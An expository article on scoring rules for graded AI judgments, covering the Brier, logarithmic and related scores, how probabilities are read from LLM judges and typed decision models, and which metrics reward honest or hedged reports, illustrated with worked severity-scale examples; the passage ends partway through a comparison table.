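# Scoring rules for graded AI judgments and what each one rewards

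## Graded judgments and how they are scored

A graded judgment is a verdict on an ordered scale, such as severity from 1 to 5 or confidence from low to very high. The levels need not be equally spaced, and someone using the severity scale need not have a view on whether the step from 3 to 4 is bigger than the step from 4 to 5. AI systems now give many graded judgments, often as a probability for each level instead of a single level. A scoring rule is a function that takes those probabilities and the true level and returns a number. Evaluators average this number over many cases to compare models, and developers can train on it, so the choice of rule can affect both how models rank and what they learn.

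Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed judging probability forecasts by their squared distance from what happened. Two years later the statistician I. J. Good suggested using the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Neither rule accounts for any order among the outcomes. Many weather categories, such as temperature bands, are ordered, and in 1969 Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score for them. This score depends on how far from the true category the forecaster placed the probability. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) still uses the Brier, logarithmic and ranked probability scores as its canonical examples.

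### Where AI systems give graded judgments

The most familiar case is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another model, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. Users of Microsoft's *rubric evaluators*, a preview feature of its Azure cloud service, write a rubric with several dimensions, each with a description and a weight. An LLM then scores an answer from 1 to 5 on every dimension that applies.

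*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines a typed decision model as one that takes a state (a text or a data record) and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options, and returns a probability for every option and no free text. The caller declares the options in the request, whereas the developers of an ordinary classifier fix its labels before training. The calling software is meant to use the probabilities directly, for instance by sending uncertain cases to a person.

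TypeSafe AI released the commercial model Jev on 15 September 2026, calling it a "System One" model after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question that Jev answers. Choice picks from a list, Noul gives the probability that a statement is true, and Score places the state on a rubric. The answer to a Score question is a graded judgment, made up of a score, the probabilities behind it and a confidence value. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubric as having between 2 and 10 levels.

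Competitors appeared within weeks. OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, covers yes-or-no checks, choosing from fixed options, and scoring text and images against a rubric. The company announced the API's general availability on 22 October in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). By then, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) could compare eleven typed decision models from ten developers in *XDecideBench*. Two of their test suites consist of graded questions. In one, models rate the intensity of an emotion in a text on four levels, and the other includes a five-level toxicity rating.

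Reward models are a less visible source of graded judgments. When developers train a language model on human preferences, a reward model grades the answers and training pushes the language model towards higher grades. The grade is usually a single unbounded number. Developers fit it to comparisons between pairs of answers, so it indicates which answer is better but reveals little about whether either is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the number with a distribution over a finite set of ordered quality ratings. A wide distribution indicates that an answer's quality is uncertain, and one with two peaks can represent disagreement among annotators, which a single number cannot.

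### How to get probabilities out of a model

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An evaluator can ask for a rating, stop at the position where the rating would appear, and read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a distribution over the levels, and the whole process takes only one pass through the model. *Our Own Jev* (2026) builds open typed decision models this way by giving each option a letter, reading only the probabilities of those letters, and lightly fine-tuning the model to adjust them. Other open models score an internal representation of each option instead of a letter.

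A score reflects both the model and the readout, and changing the readout can change the score a good deal. Šuppa and Kopčan read the same untuned model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two ways. Their local readout used the model's average log-probability per token over the full text of each option, and their hosted readout used the probabilities of the option letters. On their main suite, the full-text readout reduced the Brier penalty by an average of 41% relative to a uniform guess, and the letter readout reduced it by 58%. The questions in that suite had unordered options, but both readouts work the same way on a rubric.

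Tang and Zheng also report from older research that probabilities shift with the wording and order of the options, and that in models tuned to follow instructions, the most probable first token can differ from the answer the model would write out. Vendors round the probabilities too. Jev returns two decimals, and Šuppa and Kopčan received exact zeros from it, although one study that Tang and Zheng review found none in 2.4 million answers. A zero makes the logarithmic score infinite if the level it was assigned to proves true.

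The evaluator can also ask the model to write a confidence, or a probability for each level, as text. This works even where the vendor hides the token probabilities. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the difficulty of getting a usable probability from a text-generating model as one reason for typed interfaces. *Our Own Jev* objects to where the number comes from, saying that a chat model composes its confidence as text and does not compute it. Written probabilities may not sum to 1 or match the token probabilities, but once they form a distribution, a scoring rule can measure their quality as it would for any others.

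Repeated sampling estimates the distribution of a judge's ratings without using token probabilities or asking the judge to state probabilities. The evaluator runs the judge many times on the same answer and counts how often it gives each rating. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, did this with twelve judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts, collecting ten ratings per response. Even the most consistent judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, gave their most frequent rating in only 70 to 80% of runs. Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, did so in 40 to 50%. A single rating from such a judge doesn't show how much its ratings vary.

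Ten draws still give a coarse estimate. The frequencies come in tenths, and a level with a probability of 5% does not appear in about 60% of such batches. Girrbach and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours more likely tokens, so their counts are somewhat more concentrated than the model's own probabilities. Sampling has one advantage when a judge writes out its reasoning before the rating, because repeated runs cover many lines of reasoning, while the token probabilities from a single run depend on only one.

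### Point reports and forecast distributions

A forecast distribution gives a probability to every level of the scale. A point report gives a single level or number instead. Jev's score field is a point report. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities. Girrbach and colleagues compute the same kind of average from the token probabilities of judge models. For the stronger judges, this average correlates at about 0.6 with ratings from humans or GPT-4, so it can be a useful summary. It also breaks ties, which are common with whole-number ratings. When Llama 70B gave whole-number ratings on a five-point scale, it rated the response that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least equal in 92.6%, so over two fifths of the pairs were ties.

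But the average discards the shape of the distribution. A judge certain of level 3 and a judge split evenly between levels 1 and 5 both get an average of 3. The average also treats the steps between levels as equal. *SO-Arena* (2026), another benchmark of typed decision models, avoids this assumption because the order of the levels does not establish that they are equally spaced. It gives credit for nearness only to adjacent levels, and that credit is bounded.

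An average reported alone can make an uncertain judgment look firm, as an experiment on Jev shows. Imperatrice and colleagues described a shoplifting case, asked for a sentence on an ordered scale from 3 to 9 months, and put an irrelevant line about the sum of two dice before the case. The average sentence was near the middle of the scale, at 6.25 months when the dice summed to 3 and 6.55 months when they summed to 9. But Jev's confidence value, which falls as probability spreads away from the most probable level, averaged at most 17.6% for any sum of the dice.

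Reporting only the top answer can hide even more. In another test, Imperatrice and colleagues offered Jev a certain outcome and a gamble, and described the consequences first as gains and then as losses. Jev chose the certain outcome in 100% of the answers under gains and 97% under losses, a drop of only 3 percentage points, but the probability it gave the gamble rose by 34 points. Those options had no order, but the same thing can happen on a severity scale whenever probability shifts between levels without changing which one is most probable.

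### Notation

Number the levels from 1 (lowest) to $K$ (highest). A forecast distribution is a list $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ of probabilities that sum to 1. The cumulative probability

$$F_k = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k$$

is the probability that the true level is $k$ or lower. $F_K$ is always 1, which leaves $K-1$ informative values, one for each boundary between neighbouring levels. The lists $p$ and $F$ hold the same information, since $p_k = F_k - F_{k-1}$ (with $F_0 = 0$). The difference is that $F$ depends on the order. Swapping two levels only rearranges the numbers in $p$, but it can produce new numbers in $F$.

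The ordinal reward model is a case where the cumulative form does real work. Give the answer that annotators chose the rating distribution $p$, and let $F'$ be the cumulative distribution of the answer they rejected. The model's probability that the chosen answer has the higher rating is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \, F'_{k-1}.$$

The sum runs over every rating the chosen answer might have and gives the probability that the other answer is rated strictly lower. Training raises this probability. Ties add nothing to it, so if both answers are certain to be rated 4, the probability is zero.

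Write $y$ for the true level and $S(p, y)$ for the score that forecast $p$ receives when $y$ is true. Scores here are penalties, so lower is better. Over $N$ cases the average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S\big(p^{(n)}, y^{(n)}\big),$$

where $p^{(n)}$ and $y^{(n)}$ are the forecast and the true level in case $n$. This is the figure that benchmarks report. The expected score is a theoretical quantity. If the levels occur with probabilities $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, a forecaster who reports $p$ can expect

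$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \, S(p, k).$$

Statisticians call a rule proper when no report has a lower expected score than $q$ itself.

A meteorologist can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer, but for AI judgments the true level $y$ often depends on human raters. In the toxicity suite that Šuppa and Kopčan use, $y$ is the median rating of three annotators from the country or region in question. When they compared the five-level toxicity labels for matching items in English and another language, the labels differed in 54% of the pairs, and by two or more levels in 17%. A good score on such data means agreement with a particular panel of raters.

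### Three forecasts for one case

Suppose that several models rate incident reports on a five-level severity scale, with 5 the most severe, and that the true level of one report is 4. Three of the models return these forecasts:

| Forecast | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (true) | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Far | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

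In cumulative form, Near is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1), Far is (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), and Cautious is (0, 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1).

Near, Far and Cautious all make level 4 the most probable, so an evaluator who keeps only the most probable level marks all three correct. Their averages are 3.7 for Near, 2.6 for Far and 4.0 for Cautious. Far's average rounds to 3, even though Far gives level 3 no probability. Jev's confidence formula would give about 0.58 for Near, 0 for Far and 0.5 for Cautious, whatever the true level is.

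Near and Far both give the true level a probability of 0.5. Near splits the remainder between the two neighbouring levels, while Far puts most of it on level 1, the mildest incident on the scale. Cautious gives the true level only 0.4 but places nothing more than one level away. An engineer deciding whether to get up at night for the incident would probably prefer Cautious to Far. Someone who considers only the probability given to the true level would rank Near and Far equal and Cautious last. The standard scoring rules differ in whether they take into account how far the remaining probability lies from the true level.

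## Why a score must reward honest reports

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May, his forecasts classed conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results in one table:

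| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured his success by the percentage of correct forecasts, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who predicted no tornado all 2,803 times would have been right 98.2% of the time.

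Yet Finley's forecasts contained information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his all-clears. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that the warnings covered slightly more than half of the tornadoes. The percentage correct doesn't reflect this, because a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would lose the 28 hits but avoid the 72 false alarms, and so make 44 more correct forecasts than Finley.

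Within six months Gilbert and two others had proposed replacements. Gilbert subtracted the hits that a forecaster could expect by luck, and gave Finley 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, minus the share of quiet periods in which he had raised a false alarm, and got 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.142. All three measures give zero to someone who never forecasts a tornado, but Finley's score varies widely between them.

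When graded judgments are scored by how often they match human ratings, a judge can also score well without reading what it grades. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings. A baseline that gave constant answers without reading the replies matched the human level 60.0% of the time. Jev matched it 48.6% of the time when it chose among the levels as options and 44.4% through its Score question, and three LLM judges scored between 39.2% and 54.6%. Of the judges in the main comparison, only Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight typed decision model, beat the baseline, with 63.1% in one of its two modes.

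### Hedging and proper scores

A forecaster paid by the percentage of correct forecasts would do well by never predicting a tornado, whatever the weather map showed. Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein studied this kind of temptation in 1967 and called it hedging. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) defines hedging as issuing a probability that differs from one's true belief. Hedging benefits the forecaster if it improves the expected score.

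A proper score leaves nothing to gain from hedging. In the notation for penalties, a score $S$ is proper if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \, S(q, k) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \, S(p, k)$$

for every belief $q$ and every report $p$. The left side is the expected penalty for an honest report. The score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least to Good's 1952 paper on the logarithmic score.

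A scoring rule must be strictly proper, not just proper, to reward honesty. A rule that gives every forecast the same score is proper, because lying can't improve the score, but it gives forecasters no reason to tell the truth. Exact-match accuracy has a milder form of this defect. Applied to a forecast distribution, it awards 1 if the most probable level is the true level and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery class this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. An honest distribution does at least as well as any other, but every distribution with the same most probable level does equally well. That is why accuracy could not distinguish between Near, Far and Cautious in the severity example.

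If hedging scores better than honest reporting, an evaluator who picks the best-scoring of several models will pick one that hedges, and training on the score pushes a model toward hedging, even if no model intends to deceive anyone. "Honest" here means only that the report matches the probabilities the model's own information supports.

The definition also assumes that somebody eventually observes the true level. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, consider peer review of manuscripts, where nobody observes it. Their method compares reviewers in pairs and uses a proper score to reward agreement. They prove that an honest review then has the best expected score if reviewers share the same prior beliefs, cannot influence one another and care only about their expected score.

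Most AI benchmarks simply treat a human label as the outcome. If the raters are lenient, the best report under a proper score is lenient too. Even the way a benchmark rounds its labels can matter. Rao and Callison-Burch average several raters' levels and round halves up. On ELLIPSE, a set of learner essays, 46.8% of the averages fall exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider's chosen levels there averaged 0.46 below the labels, and rounding halves down would have almost eliminated that gap.

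### One belief, three best answers

Many evaluations collect only a point report, not a distribution. Honesty is then harder to define, because a single level cannot express a whole belief. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of (0.40, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30) to severity levels 1 to 5 for an incident. The judge believes the incident is probably either trivial or critical, but cannot tell which. The table shows the judge's expected result for each possible report under three common measures.

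| Report | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40** | 1.75 | 6.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | **1.55** | 3.55 |
| 2.75 | 0 | 1.625 | **2.99** |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 2.25 | 8.05 |

Exact-match accuracy favours level 1, the mode, because it is the single most probable level.

Absolute error is the number of levels between the report and the true level, and its expected value is lowest when the judge reports level 2, the median. Moving the report from 1 to 2 adds one level of error if the true level is 1, which has probability 0.40, and removes one level otherwise, which has probability 0.60, so the move lowers the expected error. Moving from 2 to 3 adds one level with probability 0.55 and removes one with probability 0.45, which raises the expected error, so the judge should stop at 2.

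Under squared error, the expected penalty for a report $x$ is the variance of the belief plus the squared distance from its mean:

$$2.9875 + (x - 2.75)^2.$$

The best report is therefore the mean, 2.75. If the form accepts only whole levels, the best report is 3, because it has the lowest expected squared error of any whole level. The judge thinks level 3 is only 5% likely to be true. A judge who reports it has made no mistake, even though it is a bad answer to the question "how severe is this incident?"

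Each of these measures is sound for the quantity it elicits. The mode is appropriate when all misses are equally bad, and the median when a miss gets worse by the same amount with every level. The mean suits someone who wants the average severity of a thousand incidents, provided the levels are equally spaced. Problems arise when the question and the measure don't match. A judge told to name the most likely level but scored on squared error can expect a penalty of 6.05 for following that instruction, about twice the expected penalty for reporting the mean.

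Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly such a mismatch can distort a comparison. He simulated a volatile asset price and had three forecasters predict it 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean. The "optimist" always said 5, and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But by absolute error the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, despite ignoring the data. The prices were strongly skewed, so their median was well below their mean, and absolute error penalized the statistician for reporting the mean. A fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge but reported the median, scored 0.86.

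Gneiting proposes that the evaluator either announce the measure in advance, so that forecasters can work out their best report, or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a measure for which that quantity is the best report. He calls such a measure consistent for the quantity. Murphy and Harald Daan made much the same point in 1985, when they wrote of giving forecasters a "directive". Prompts for LLM judges seldom include one. For example, "rate the severity from 1 to 5" doesn't specify whether the evaluator wants the mode, median or mean.

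### Paying for the probability of the true level

Asking for the whole distribution avoids this ambiguity, but the evaluator still needs a rule for scoring it. The obvious rule is to score the judge by the probability it gave to the true level. This rewards confidence in the right answer and is easy to understand.

It is also improper. If the judge in the example reports its belief honestly, it receives 0.40 with probability 0.40, 0.15 with probability 0.15, and so on:

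$$0.40^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.285.$$

If the AI judge puts all its probability on level 1, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.40 and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.40. It can earn 40% more by claiming to be certain of level 1, even though it thinks level 1 is probably wrong.

When a judge believes one level is more probable than any other, it maximizes its expected reward by putting all the reported probability on that level. The expected reward is $\sum_k q_k p_k$, an average of the believed probabilities $q_k$ weighted by the reported probabilities $p_k$, so it is greatest when all the weight is on the largest $q_k$. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score and list it as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Jolliffe and Stephenson describe the version for yes-or-no events, where the penalty is the gap between the forecast and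 the outcome. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and 0.40 for saying 100%. If the forecaster thinks the event is less than 50% likely, the best forecast is 0%, and at exactly 50% every forecast has the same expected penalty.

Under zero-one accuracy, certainty about level 1 also scores 0.40, the same as the honest distribution. The linear score gives the honest distribution less than it gives certainty, so it rewards overconfidence. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, so they avoid both faults.

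### Measures computed over a whole test set

A proper score is defined for one forecast and one outcome. Galdran (2023) points out in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* that a proper score can judge a single case, while several popular measures can only be computed on a set of cases. When a measure scores the set as a whole, a forecaster may be able to improve the total by misreporting some cases to make up for others.

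Expected calibration error (ECE) is the clearest example. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. ECE is useful as a diagnostic but fails as an incentive, first because a model can score perfectly without any knowledge of individual cases. Galdran gives the example of a disease that affects 60% of a population. A model that returns 0.6 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but has no predictive ability.

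ECE can also reward a judge for lying about its confidence. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, of which only 60 are right, and 100 answers at 100% confidence, all of them right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. If the judge instead reports 80% for the answers it is certain of, all 200 answers fall into one bin, 160 of them are right, and the ECE drops to zero.

A judge who reports the exact probability of every statement can still get a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than one who always says 0.5. Imagine 1,000 statements, 100 for each of the probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The first judge's reports fall into ten bins, and chance variation within each bin produces an average ECE of about 0.032. The second judge's reports all fall into one bin, where the variation mostly cancels, so the ECE averages about 0.010.

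Selecting by ECE alone can also favor the worse prompt in real results. Rao and Callison-Burch asked Jev whether students' chemistry answers met given criteria. A bare yes-or-no question had the better ECE, 0.077 compared with 0.096 for a prompt that offered the verdicts as a choice and defined each one. But the prompt with definitions was more accurate, at 81.0% compared with 69.4%, and its probabilities better separated the met criteria from the unmet ones.

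Quadratic weighted kappa is the customary measure of agreement on ordered scales, and it deals with Finley's problem directly. It compares the judge's squared errors with those it would make if its levels were shuffled among the cases. With $x_n$ for the judge's level in case $n$ and $y_n$ for the label,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} (x_n - y_n)^2}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} (x_m - y_n)^2}.$$

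Perfect agreement gives 1. A judge who always names the same level gets 0, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing. A constant answer on HelpSteer2 therefore gets 0, however often it is right.

But the denominator depends on the judge's own answers and grows as they spread out, so kappa can reward exaggeration. Suppose the judge's belief is (0.3, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.1) for half of a large set of essays and the mirror image, (0.1, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.3), for the other half. Level 2 is the mode, median and mean of the first belief, and level 4 is all three for the second. If the beliefs are accurate, reporting 2 and 4 gives an accuracy of 60%, a mean squared error of 1.2 and a kappa of 0.625. Reporting 1 and 5 instead halves the accuracy to 30% and raises the squared error to 2.2, yet kappa rises to 0.645. This happens because the more extreme reports raise the denominator from 3.2 to 6.2, a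 larger proportional increase than in the squared error.

Skill scores have a related but much smaller flaw. A skill score is the proportional improvement of a score over that of a reference forecast, usually the base rate. If the base rate comes from earlier data, the reference penalty is a fixed number and a proper score stays proper. The same is true of the uniform guess that Šuppa and Kopčan used as their reference. But evaluators often calculate the base rate from the test cases themselves, and Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the Brier skill score is then proper only in the limit of a large sample.

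Suppose a forecaster thinks each of ten cases has a 20% chance of being positive. If only one turns out positive, the reference forecast's penalty is small, so the forecaster's errors count for more in the ratio. The forecaster can therefore gain by lowering the forecasts to suit such samples. Excluding samples in which all ten outcomes are the same, where the ratio is undefined, the best forecast is about 0.186 instead of 0.20. The gain in expected skill is only around 0.001 and shrinks as the sample grows, so it is negligible on a benchmark with thousands of cases.

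Meteorologists call a score equitable if, like kappa, it gives all uninformative forecasts the same mark. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a score for probabilities of a yes-or-no event cannot be both equitable and strictly proper if it is an average over separate cases. Among forecasters who repeat one number regardless of the case, a strictly proper score must give the best expected mark to the one who repeats the base rate, while an equitable score must treat them all alike. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety the more fundamental requirement. An evaluator can still use a strictly proper score to detect a Finley-style forecast, but must also score the base rate and compare the two.

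### Reading a level from a judge's distribution

An application often needs a single level even when the judge returns a full distribution. The decoding rule, which selects that level, should follow from the measure, as in the severity example. Greedy decoding, in which a language model outputs its most probable token, gives the mode. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary decoding can be suboptimal when evaluators measure scores by squared or absolute error. It proposed using sampled responses to estimate the answer with the best expected result on the chosen measure, which for squared error is the mean. *RELISH* (2026) reports that this method improved on greedy decoding in tests of sentiment and text similarity. The method cannot correct poor probabilities, however, and *TRACT* (2025) warns that error can remain high in a model fine-tuned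 with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a direct test of how much the decoding rule matters. Jev's Choice question normally returns the most probable option, and they rounded the average level from its Score question to the nearest whole level. On 525 ratings of dialogue turns, with three levels each, Score matched the human label 10.5 percentage points more often than Choice. To find out whether the rule was responsible, they applied each rule to each set of probabilities:

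| Probabilities from | Most probable level | Rounded expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Jev Choice | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| Jev Score | 64.6% | 66.7% |

Swapping the rule changed accuracy by 0.8 points in one case and 2.1 in the other. Swapping the probabilities changed it by 8.4 or 11.3 points. So most or all of Score's advantage came from better probabilities rather than averaging.

One result in the table looks odd. The most probable level should do best on exact matches, but with Score's probabilities it did worse. The most probable level is the best report only if the probabilities are accurate, and according to TypeSafe AI's documentation, Score evaluates every level separately and is weak in numerical calibration. The labels may also have contributed. They are rounded averages of several raters' ratings, and 32.6% of them fall on the middle level, compared with 26.5% of individual ratings.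 A rounded average from the judge is drawn to the middle in the same way.

Studies of LLM judges mostly find a larger benefit from averaging. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the mode across four judge models, several prompt formats and two benchmarks. The task was to identify which of two responses humans preferred, with half a point for declaring a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results on the RewardBench benchmark when judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without writing out any reasoning first:

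| Reading of the distribution | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole score | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Rounding the mean removes more than half of its advantage, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from its finer scale, which can break ties. The most probable scores were tied in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's, and in those cases the mean picked the right response 72% and 69% of the time. Breaking ties therefore accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points that GPT-4o gained, and about 6.7 of Llama's 7.1. The mean ranks responses well, but that doesn't make it a better estimate of the level a human would assign, which is what Rao and Callison-Burch measured.

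Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also measured ranking, using the rank correlation between judges' scores and human labels. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, the expected score did better than the most probable score in most of the valid runs. The best scale was less predictable. They tried five, ranging from 1–3 to 1–100, and each did best in at least one combination.

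How much averaging helps depends on how spread out the distribution is. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models score political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the answers bunched on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, improved the measurements more than having the models compare texts in pairs. But on one dataset the 70B model was much more confident in its top answer than the 8B model, so averaging smoothed its scores less.

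Written reasoning has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench fell from about 10% of the scale to 4% when it explained its reasoning before scoring a response. Once a judge's reasoning has reached a score of 7, the judge puts nearly all the probability on 7, so the mean and the mode are almost equal.

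## The Brier and logarithmic scores

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that meteorologists had argued about verification for more than half a century, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that now carries his name adds up squared differences. Let $o_k$ be 1 for the true level and 0 for every other level. Then

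$$B(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - o_k)^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2 .$$

The Brier penalty ranges from 0, for certainty about the right level, to 2, for certainty about a wrong one. For yes-or-no questions, many authors count only the "yes" term, which halves every value.

The logarithmic score is shorter:

$$L(p, y) = -\ln p_y .$$

Machine-learning researchers call the logarithmic score log-loss or cross-entropy. It is 0 when the forecaster was certain and right, 0.693 when the true level had a probability of one half, and it has no upper limit. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, points out that if the cases are independent, the total score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. Over 100 such cases, a judge who gives each true level a probability of 0.5 gives the whole series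 a probability about five billion times higher than a judge who gives each true level 0.4.

### What a misreport costs

Both scores are strictly proper, and the proofs also give the price of a misreport. Suppose the forecaster believes $q$ and reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$\sum_k q_k B(p, k) = \Big(1 - \sum_k q_k^2\Big) + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 .$$

The bracket depends only on the belief, so the forecaster's report does not affect it. The remaining sum is the squared Euclidean distance between report and belief. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, which proves the claim.

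For the logarithmic score the same split gives

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k + \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} .$$

The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of the belief, and again the forecaster has no control over it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it needs a short argument to show that it is never negative. For any positive $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Summing over the levels that the forecaster thinks possible,

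$$\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - 1 \;\le\; 0 .$$

The left side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if $p_k = q_k$ on all those levels, which leaves no probability for any other level.

Take the judge from the previous section who believed (0.40, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30) and could earn 40% more under the linear score by claiming certainty about level 1. Here are that judge's expected penalties:

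| Report | Expected Brier | Expected logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| The honest belief | 0.715 | 1.392 |
| 0.2 on every level | 0.800 | 1.609 |
| Certainty about level 1 | 1.200 | infinite |

The two distances weight errors differently. Someone who believes an event is 50% likely and reports 40% is off by ten percentage points, and so is someone who believes 11% and reports 1%. Each loses 0.02 in expectation on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, the first forecaster still loses about 0.02, but the second loses 0.169, roughly eight times as much. For small errors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is close to half the sum of $(p_k - q_k)^2 / q_k$, so an error of the same size adds more to the expected loss when the level is rarer.

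Believing 1% and reporting 11% raises the expected logarithmic penalty by 0.081, less than half the increase from believing 11% and reporting 1%. The expected Brier penalty rises by the same amount in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery cite Leonard Savage's result that, for two outcomes, only a squared difference can have this symmetry. Greenberg lists four axioms from which Reinhard Selten derived the quadratic score in 1998. They require the score to be symmetric, strictly proper, unaffected by adding an impossible option, and unaffected by the order of the options. The last axiom is a substantive assumption for a severity scale, where the options have a natural order, though it seems harmless for a list of election candidates.

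### Same optimum, different rankings

If one of several forecasters reports the true probabilities, every strictly proper score will rank that forecaster first in the long run. This guarantee doesn't apply when all the forecasters are wrong to some degree, as real models are. Du (2020) notes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecast systems differently. The rankings can differ because each score measures distance from the truth in its own way.

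Suppose 5% of incidents are critical, and one model always puts the chance at 1% while another always puts it at 12%. The 1% forecast is closer to the true rate in squared distance, so its expected Brier score is better (0.098 against 0.105). But it understates a rare event fivefold, and its expected logarithmic score is worse (0.240 against 0.227). Which model is better depends on whether underestimating by four percentage points is a smaller mistake than overestimating by seven, and propriety does not determine that.

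The three severity forecasts from the first section, for an incident whose true level was 4, show what the two scores have in common. The table adds two more forecasts for the same incident:

| Forecast | Probabilities for levels 1 to 5 | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.42 | 0.693 |
| Far | (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.42 | 0.693 |
| Cautious | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.54 | 0.916 |
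| Scattered | (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40, 0.15) | 0.45 | 0.916 |
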